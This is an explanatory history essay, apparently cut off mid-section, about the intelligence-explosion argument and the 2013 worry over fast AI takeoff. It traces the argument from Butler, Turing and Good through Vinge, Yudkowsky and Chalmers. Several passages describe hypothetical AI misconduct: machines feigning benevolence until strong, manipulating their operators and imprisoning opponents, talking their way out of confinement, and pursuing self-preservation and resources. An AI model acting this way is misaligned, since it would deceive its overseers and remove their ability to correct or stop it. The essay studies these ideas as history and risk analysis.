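# Why rapid AI progress was seen as a danger around 2013, and how the argument developed

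## AI and the worry about it in 2013

Around 2013 a small group of researchers and donors believed that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity or take control of its future, and that the speed of AI progress was a large part of the danger. They argued that once people built a machine as good as humans at designing AI, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Humans would soon share the planet with something far more capable than themselves, and would have had very little time to get its goals right. The mathematician I. J. Good had published the core of this idea in 1965.

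Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. Takeoff might be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. An intelligence explosion is the sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration that would result.

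Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) points out that those intentions can belong to one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system that faithfully serves a dictator is therefore aligned too. Most of the people worried about AI in 2013 used an older and more demanding term, Friendly AI, which meant advanced AI with goals that are reliably good for people in general.

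### What AI could do

AI in 2012 and 2013 was a collection of narrow tools. Chess programs, for example, played chess better than any human but could do nothing else.

The news came from neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections until the output fits a set of examples. The idea was decades old, but hardware had only just become fast enough to train networks with many layers, a method known as deep learning. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto applied it to image recognition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017 reprint) describes how they trained a network with 60 million adjustable parameters to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. On new photographs, the network's first guess was still wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five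 guesses all missed the right answer 17.0% of the time, but both error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier system.

In December 2013 the London company DeepMind presented a network that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Burden and colleagues list human-level play in most Atari games among the successes of deep learning, but that came with a later version, in 2015. Neither the Atari network nor the image network could do the other's task, and neither could write code.

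The computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled about every two years since 1960. Around 2012, according to figures collected by Burden and colleagues, it began to double every few months, but people could see this pattern only after several more years of data.

### Who was worried

The oldest of the three organisations that matter here is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It originally meant to build safe advanced AI itself, and later turned to the safety problems that anyone's advanced AI would pose. Burden and colleagues date its change of name to 2012, but MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. The discrepancy probably arose because the institute agreed to change its name in December 2012, as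 part of the sale of its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University.

MIRI was tiny, with three full-time researchers working on Friendly AI, and it relied on donations. From March 2013 to February 2014 it took in about $1.66 million, based on the items in its *2013 in Review* (2014). Nearly a third of that was a single donation of cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb, worth $525,000 when he gave it. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gave $100,000. None of the money came from grant-making bodies. When MIRI asked its larger donors how they had first come across it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's blog posts.

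The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had more conventional backing. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. In the spring of 2014 it had a budget of about £700,000 a year and 12 staff, nine of them researchers, according to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Only part of that budget and staff went to work on AI. More than 80% of the money came from industry and academic funders, who had their own priorities, and one large project studied shared risks in the insurance business. Only Bostrom and one colleague, Daniel Dewey, could spend nearly all their time on what they thought most important. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had hired just two people as technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012.

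Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) barely existed in 2013. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to CSER (2021), the centre originated in a Copenhagen taxi, where Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price discussed global catastrophes. The astronomer Martin Rees then joined them, and they announced the centre in November 2012. The announcement drew press attention, but the centre had no building or long-term funding at the time, according to a 2013 post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Seventeen months after the launch, it had £60,000 of seed money from Tallinn, some smaller sums and no research programme, and the man running it was still employed partly by FHI.

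Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a survey by an American grantmaker, counted seven groups concerned with such risks in general. Together they spent a few million dollars a year, and FHI and MIRI were the largest, at about $1.1 million each. (MIRI's donations for 2013 were higher than that because its income had just jumped by about 75%.)

The groups also overlapped a great deal. Tallinn funded work at both MIRI and CSER, Carl Shulman was on MIRI's staff and an associate of FHI, and the heads of MIRI and FHI wrote together. So when several texts from these years agree, they are closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

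### Three meanings of "rapid"

A person who calls AI progress dangerously rapid might mean any of three things:

- Early arrival: human-level AI will come soon, whatever happens afterwards.
- Fast year-on-year progress: AI systems are visibly getting better at a high rate now.
- Self-reinforcing acceleration: after AI reaches roughly human level, it will speed up its own development.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. Human-level AI could arrive in 2090, after decades of slow progress, and superintelligence could follow within a week. Human-level AI could also have arrived in 2020 and then improved slowly.

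The worry in 2013 rested mainly on the idea that AI progress would reinforce itself and accelerate, rather than on a prediction that human-level AI would arrive soon. In MIRI's summary of the case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so nobody could be very confident that it would come in the next few decades. They asked readers only to allow for the possibility. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Anna Salamon were a little bolder in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), the fullest short statement of the argument from this period, but they didn't predict early arrival either. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following through an intelligence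 explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would do enormous good. When MIRI (2013) set out its strategy for the year, it listed agnosticism about AI timelines among the assumptions behind its strategic research.

Visible progress in AI played an even smaller part in the argument. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), which makes the case to a general audience in seven pages, went online in December 2013, more than a year after the image-recognition result. Its examples of what computers do better than people are arithmetic and chess, and it does not mention deep learning.

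Muehlhauser and Bostrom also describe how slow progress could make the danger worse. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence remain very hard to find, there will be plenty of cheap computing power to run them on when someone finds them. They call this surplus a computing overhang. People could copy the new AI across the available hardware until AIs outnumber humans, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. The longer the software takes, the bigger the overhang and the more sudden the takeoff. Deep learning doesn't fit this account well, because its progress after 2012 came partly from using more and more computation, so some of the spare hardware was already being used. But the argument helps explain the fears of 2013, since on this reasoning even people who expected AGI to come late had reason to worry.

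The order of events supports this too. Bostrom started a book about existential risks in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. According to Sandberg, an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence* (2014) circulated at a conference in January 2011, well before the image-recognition result. MIRI's 2013 research agenda also had little to do with existing systems. It concerned questions in mathematical logic, such as how a program that rewrites itself could prove that its successor is trustworthy.

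However, in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on FHI's history, Ough (2025) links the institute's growing interest in AI to the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s. The 2010 summary also mentions better learning algorithms, enormous datasets and faster hardware as advantages that earlier researchers lacked. These developments probably made the subject easier to take seriously, but given Sandberg's dates, they are unlikely to have started the worry.

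Visible progress did much more to bring in other people. When leading AI researchers signed an open letter on beneficial AI in early 2015, CRASSH, the Cambridge research centre that housed CSER, answered the question "Why now?" by pointing to rapid improvement in image and speech recognition, robotics and self-driving cars. It also reassured readers that human-level AI was still decades away, possibly centuries.

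The original argument was not about AI as it stood in 2013, so the weakness of AI at the time did not refute it, and a better image classifier did almost nothing to support it.

### The argument in five premises

The summaries of 2010 and 2014 contain the same five steps, though neither MIRI nor FHI set the argument out as a numbered list.

1. Machines can do AI research. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that can do intellectual work in general can do this too. Muehlhauser and Bostrom start the whole process from an AI that is as skilled as people are at designing AI systems. They see no reason for progress to stop at that level, since human intelligence is an accident of evolution and physics allows far more.

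2. The gains compound. An AI that improves itself also improves the thing doing the improving, so the next step should come sooner or be larger. Yudkowsky and colleagues were frank that a second pressure works against this one: researchers find the easiest improvements first, and what remains gets harder. They expected the compounding to win, largely because of the spare hardware and because humans are probably nowhere near the best possible design for a mind. In 2010 they offered no calculation. Yudkowsky spent part of early 2013 on a report that tried to put the question in economic terms.

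3. Speed makes errors permanent. People usually discover what is wrong with a technology by using it, and then they fix it. If an AI with the wrong goals goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, nobody gets the chance. Humans would then be in the position of chimpanzees hoping to negotiate with humans, in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's comparison. Testing beforehand might not help much, because, as Yudkowsky and colleagues warned, an unsafe AI could imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop.

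4. Safety work needs time. If an intelligence explosion can outrun the researchers and policymakers who are trying to make it safe, they have to finish most of their work before it begins. How much work that is, nobody knew. MIRI divided its open problems into mathematical ones, which it could at least state, and philosophical ones, such as working out what humanity's values would be on reflection, which it said were too confusing even to state crisply.

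5. Competition removes that time. A developer who stops to be careful may lose to one who does not. Muehlhauser and Bostrom use this against the suggestion that one could simply lock a dangerous AI away from the internet. Even if the lock held, rival teams would probably be close behind, and they might be less cautious. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that a treaty could restrain everyone, because AI would offer such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors.

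The first two premises are predictions about technology, and together they imply a fast takeoff. The third is about why a fast takeoff would be so dangerous, and the last two are about why people would probably be unprepared for it. A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, if the gains do not compound, people may have plenty of chances to correct mistakes, but companies or governments in a race could still neglect safety for years.

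None of the five explains why the AI would do harm. The argument also needs a claim about goals, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom make in two parts. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at finding effective plans, can serve any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. And nearly any goal, even proving a mathematical theorem, gives a machine reason to preserve itself and gather resources, including those people need to live. They see the basic danger as handing control of the future to machines that may not share human values. A sudden takeoff increases that danger, but a superintelligence that arrived overnight could still do enormous good if it had the right goals.

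## Warnings before deep learning, 1863 to 2012

All five premises were in print by 1970. The statistician I. J. Good had stated three of them. The other two came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who worried about automation, and Maxwell Cade, a British science writer who worried about rivalry between nations. No one put the premises together until much later, and people who believed in an intelligence explosion were also slow to start treating it as bad news.

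### Machines that make machines

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in the colony. Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) applies the theory of evolution to watches and steam engines. Butler suggests that machines are a new kingdom of life and are developing much faster than plants or animals ever did. People breed machines by keeping the useful ones, and keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, so he predicts that humans will in the course of ages become the inferior race. He calls for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is no longer possible, human servitude has already begun.

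*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, overstates the threat in Butler's letter by listing it under existential risk. Butler, who was at least half joking, expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines would always need people to feed and mend them and to help them reproduce. Machinery already helped to make machinery, but Butler found it hard even to imagine a machine that bred by itself. The letter reaches the conclusion of the later argument, that humans lose control, but has almost none of its premises. In the letter, the loss is slow and intelligence hardly matters.

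The mathematician John von Neumann took up the part that Butler found hard to imagine. A machine that makes things normally makes things simpler than itself. In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann argued that this is true only below a certain level of complexity, and that above it an automaton can build others as complex as itself or more complex. He returned to the subject in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, the basis of his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In a passage from that book that Muehlhauser quotes, he spoke of a "critical size" above which the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others with more potential than itself.

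Muehlhauser thinks von Neumann's Illinois lectures came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The vocabulary was similar, but according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the lectures were an attempt at a logical theory of life, and the threshold was the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, adds that von Neumann hoped to get complex automata that could solve practical problems. His automata improve as organisms do, by copying themselves with occasional mutations, and don't have to understand their own design. The argument of 2013 depends on machines that do understand their design, because deliberate redesign can be much faster than mutation and selection.

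Alan Turing came closer to a warning. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio talk, he reasoned that because a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, given the right program and enough storage, it could be programmed to behave like a brain if a brain is a machine of that general sort. He guessed that this would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and admitted that nobody knew how to write the program. He said that a machine that could think might think better than people do, and that even if they kept it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. Once machines began to think, he said, they would soon outstrip human powers, and people should expect them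 to take control at some stage.

It is not obvious how seriously Turing meant this, but he seems to have been joking about a danger he believed in. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, treats the remarks as satire. Newspapers of the late 1940s were already warning readers that electronic brains might reduce them to "degenerate serfs", and the article presents Turing as a sane voice making fun of this coverage. It points out that he likened the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, and that he cited *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel. But his next remarks in the radio talk suggest he was also serious. He explained that nobody worries about pigs and rats because they have lived alongside people for so long without getting much cleverer. The danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote",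 and could reasonably make people anxious. He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

In a passage of the *Heretical Theory* talk that the blog article quotes, Turing imagined machines that never died and sharpened their wits by talking to each other, but he did not suggest that they would design their successors.

### I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

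Good described how the danger could arise. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, tells his life story from conversations with his friends. Good won the mathematics prizes at Cambridge, then broke German codes at Bletchley Park, where he became Turing's chief statistician and the two talked about intelligent machines. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and died in 2009, aged 92.

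*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) already contains the first two premises on its last page. It is the printed version of a lecture that Good gave at IBM in December 1958 about the Perceptron, an early neural network. Good wrote that once somebody builds a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people can set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion later, to talks that Good gave in 1962.

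The same page has the first version of the fourth premise, that people need time to prepare. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition by starting it earlier and give people a chance to adapt. In the later worry about a computing overhang, the danger also comes from software arriving late.

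Good described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter in a book of half-developed scientific ideas that he edited. He suggested that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, many times the money would probably be enough to build one that matched a human baby, and a small percentage more would be enough to match the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than any previous progress in a science, with medicine making giant strides every month. He wanted the world to end up with a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, he thought they would probably decide to join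 up.

The chapter also includes two early objections to the idea that gains compound. Good suggested that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large, though he thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer. An associate editor of the book added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

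The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up one paragraph of a long monograph that is mostly about memory, meaning and neural networks. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
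3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step is sound as long as better machines are possible. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a much better designer than people are, so it ought to be able to improve on their design. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes to make. The improvements could get smaller every time, and the series could level off not far above where it began. With "unquestionably", Good therefore asserted the whole second premise, that the improvements compound, and he offered only a little support for it. That support came in his answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point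 in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if a machine of ordinary intelligence was possible at all, then one at double the price would probably be ultraintelligent.

The definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that surpassed people at designing AI but was bad at poetry could still start the process. The 1959 lecture requires only a machine that is "good enough", which is closer to the premise that Muehlhauser and Bostrom used half a century later. Yudkowsky and colleagues also changed the emphasis when they credited Good with the idea of machines that make themselves smarter. Good mainly had in mind machines that design other machines, and he introduced self-improvement to cover the case of a machine too selfish to design its own replacement.

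Good's paragraph ends by saying that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the paragraph often leave out this condition. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine itself for the method of controlling it. People could trust the machine's advice only if it were already docile, and Good does not explain where that initial docility comes from. According to Muehlhauser, Good suggested something similar in 1982. Philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, so Good thought one approach to building an ethical machine might be to build an ultraintelligent one first and ask it.

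Good believed in the explosion and saw the danger, but he still wanted the machine built early. His monograph begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He said little in defense of this beyond remarking that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". He had seen an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, and proposed to value the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that the value could be negative, since people might become redundant.

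Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiographical note, in the third person, to go with an award from a computing society. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In the note, Good attributed the sentence about survival to the Cold War and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. Competition, the fifth premise, had reversed his conclusion. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew it existed, so it is unlikely to have influenced anyone before Barrat printed it in 2013.

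Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) answered people who thought they could always pull the plug. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, the machine could recommend who should operate it, advise paying them well, and choose older men who were not afraid of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians.

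Hardly any of Good's argument depends on rapid AI progress. The machine gives advice that sounds sensible, people take it, and this could go on for decades. Turing had assumed that whoever controlled the power supply would still want to cut the machine's power when the time came, and Good showed how that could stop being true. His is therefore one of the earliest arguments about losing control of AI that would still hold in a slow takeoff.

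The 1970 paper also proposed an association to deal with the dangers, but none appeared. Good argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

### Fast machines and rival nations

The third premise, that speed makes mistakes permanent, goes back to Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began as a lecture to American scientists in December 1959. Its best evidence is a checkers program that could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of practice, so he no longer fully controlled what it did.

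Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. People might be able to understand what it was doing, but only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Someone who can switch off a machine has a similar problem if nothing tells them when to do it. In another example, a factory owner programs a plant to produce as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

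This is almost the whole third premise, but it involves a different kind of speed. Wiener worried about how quickly a machine acts, whereas the concern in 2013 was how quickly machines improve. A program that trades shares in microseconds acts quickly but may never improve quickly. Wiener expected the human brain to remain better at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising, and he did not predict an intelligence explosion. He was also less hopeful than Good that machines would be docile. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

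Rivalry between nations came into the argument in 1966, in a passage by Cade that Muehlhauser reproduces. Cade expected that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that any government that paid for one would want to use it fully. Limiting what the machine could know would make its advice worse, but setting no limits would in effect hand over the country to it. Cade still thought somebody was certain to build one, because a nation led by such an intelligence would soon dominate the world. The other major nations could then surrender control to machines of their own or accept domination by those that already had. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, has a very similar plot. In Cade's account, competition pushes governments into giving machines power. In the 2013 version of the argument, it also pushes developers into skipping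 safety work, which Cade did not discuss, perhaps because nobody was doing such work in 1966.

Opinion stayed mixed for the next two decades. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's sentence about survival, but added that the machine might instead take over and make humans redundant. He doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict which would happen. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He wanted to hurry anyway, which was the same bet that Good made in 1965. He reasoned that a deadly virus or an asteroid will come along sooner or later, and that a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. Someone who accepted everything that MIRI later said about the danger could still agree with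 Moravec if they thought the other dangers were great enough.

The pieces finally came together in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicts that technology will produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Vinge would be surprised, he wrote, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was one route, and computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biology were others. Progress that a greater intelligence drives will be much faster, and will include the creation of still greater intelligences in still less time. People might live through an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge called this the Singularity. (Von Neumann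 had used the word in conversation in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he was referring to ordinary technological progress.)

Vinge then argued that bans, confinement and built-in rules would all fail. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour versions without them.

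Vinge's argument includes all the premises except the fourth. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, and he recommended work on raising human intelligence with computers, as another path to the same event. He didn't ask for research on making the machines safe. He complained that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences, which is a fair criticism of Good's 1965 paper but not of his 1959 and 1970 papers.

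Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. If people could not automate the design work behind better hardware, the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway. Few of the early writers named a condition under which their prediction would fail. Vinge's condition tests the first premise, because his prediction depends on whether machines can do the design work.

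### From hope to danger

Many people who took up Vinge's idea were delighted by it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil became the best known of them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he fitted growth curves to the history of technology and expected that by 2045 machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He gave the dangers a chapter but opposed giving the technology up. He expected people to merge with their machines rather than compete with them. He thought an intelligence that grew out of human brains and bodies would reflect human values, and that the faster it grew, the sooner it would cure disease and old age. Most of this reassurance depends on the merger, because the growth curves don't show what goals an intelligence will have.

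Eliezer Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast. In 2000, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute with backing from two entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to bring the Singularity closer by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own code. In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled his reasoning with some embarrassment. He had assumed that if objective morality existed, a superintelligence would work it out better than any human and then act on it, so delay would only mean more deaths that the superintelligence could have prevented. He took up the question of how to give an AI good goals mainly as a precaution, in case objective morality did not exist.

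The precaution became a book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In it, Yudkowsky argued that fears of rebellious machines came from projecting human emotions onto them, and that an AI had no reason to resent its makers. He proposed an AI that treats its goals as an imperfect approximation of what its programmers meant, and so accepts their corrections. He already expected that an AI might improve itself very quickly, so the design had to be in place before that happened. But he was still fairly confident, and presented this as an engineering problem that a careful team could solve while building the AI.

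Yudkowsky's tone had changed by 2008, when his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He still warned against imagining machines as people, but the mistake that now worried him was expecting kindness from them. An AI that neither loved nor hated people could kill them because it had other uses for their atoms. He argued that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold, an idea that recalls the critical size of von Neumann and Good. A method of control that worked on a weak system might then fail on a strong one, with no time to find another. He thought safety methods should be good enough to cope with such a jump, though he did not claim to know that it would happen.

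From 2000 to 2008, Yudkowsky expected a rapid, self-reinforcing takeoff, but during that time he stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. He had seen the speed of a takeoff as a reason to hurry. Now he saw that it might leave no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. The institute's stated aims shifted similarly, and by 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were describing its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

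The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more general case for the new pessimism in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals, unless their designers prevent it. This implied that an AI could be dangerous even if no one had made an unusual mistake.

The philosopher David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, brought the subject into academic philosophy with "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He split Good's paragraph into three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and if that exists, there will soon be AI as far above humans as humans are above mice. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a decision to prevent the next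 step, or a lack of interest in taking it.

Chalmers's most useful addition was to argue that human-level AI can lead to something better if people reach it by an extendible method, one they can improve to get more intelligence. Programming and machine learning probably qualify, but having children does not, since people have always produced human-level intelligence that way without learning how to produce geniuses. This distinction answers Bowden's joke about the usual method better than Good's reply did. To get from there to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers also had to assume that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence.

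His time limits were generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. A philosopher could accept the whole argument and still expect a transition slow enough for people to debate, regulate and perhaps correct. The journal later published more than twenty responses, so by 2012 the argument had received the substantial professional criticism it had lacked since 1959.

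### Why the warnings had little effect

Part of the explanation is where the warnings appeared. Good put his in an IBM research lecture, a collection of half-developed ideas, a technical monograph about neural networks and, in 1970, an article in an environmental journal. Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper seems to have been the first to cite that article for what it says about superintelligence. In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to a mailing list for the extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Muehlhauser notes that subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early years private.

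Slow progress in AI gave people little reason to look for these warnings. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the 20th century, but AI research went through two long slumps, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. Strictly, the slumps were not evidence against an intelligence explosion. If no machine is very useful until it approaches a critical size, we should expect decades of useless machines first. But a theory that predicts no visible signs until it is nearly too late is hard to distinguish from a wrong one, and people with other priorities could reasonably ignore it.

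Worried readers also had little they could do. Butler recommended destroying every machine. Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence was unavoidable, and Moravec wanted it sooner, as Good had in 1965. Before the Singularity Institute changed course, hardly anyone apart from Good had proposed a safety programme that a person could join or fund, and nothing came of his proposal for an association.

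The case was weaker than the long list of distinguished names can make it look, because these writers were mostly passing on one line of reasoning and nobody added measurements to it. Wiener and Turing cited Butler, Good had worked with Turing, Lukasiewicz repeated Good, and Vinge quoted Good at length. A commenter under Muehlhauser's timeline complained that the list was cherry-picked because it left out the many competent people who thought the idea was wrong. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993 and got none. Early sceptics mostly did not bother to argue, though Good's own publications contain some criticisms of a few sentences each, including Bowden's remark and the editor's note of 1962.

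The warnings about AI did not persuade even specialists in catastrophic risk. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, who later helped to found CSER, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He knew about the predictions of superintelligent machines but regarded them as speculative, and gave far more attention to engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and laboratory accidents.

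The first formal response from AI researchers came from their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. In an interim report that August, the chairs described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The report was short and did not give reasons, so it shows what well-informed people believed but is not much of an argument against Good. Some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and estimate its likelihood. The panel agreed that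 better methods for checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and suggested that researchers explain to the public why they were not worried.

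## Machines that do AI research: from assumption to measurement

In 2013 the first premise, that machines can do AI research, rested almost entirely on reasoning. Good had made it true almost by definition, because his ultraintelligent machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. This leaves open what happens when a machine is good at some parts of research and bad at others. By late 2026 such machines write most of the code at some AI companies, and people can measure how much difference they make.

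### Seed AI and Eurisko

Yudkowsky pictured a small team writing the first version of a seed AI, which would then improve its own code. It would find a weak part of itself, write a better version, test it, install it and repeat the process. At the start it could be worse than people at nearly everything except programming. Since it would need only a computer, each round might take hours or minutes, and nobody outside the project would have to know about it. This picture helps explain why MIRI worked on how a program could prove that its successor is trustworthy. If a program is going to replace its own code thousands of times without supervision, its makers will want a guarantee that its goals will stay the same.

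The closest thing to a working example was Eurisko, a program that was already about 30 years old. It grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in the mid-1970s to explore elementary mathematics. AM used a couple of hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, to invent new concepts and pick out the interesting ones. It started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers and then primes, but after that it found less and less of interest. Lenat blamed the fixed heuristics, which suited sets better than the concepts AM had reached, so he wrote Eurisko, which could change its heuristics as well as invent concepts.

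Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, with a number for its worth. It would use a heuristic to alter, say, the design of a warship, run simulated battles, and raise the heuristic's worth if the new design did well. Because of the shared format, it could also apply heuristics to each other, making one more general or more specific and then testing the result the same way.

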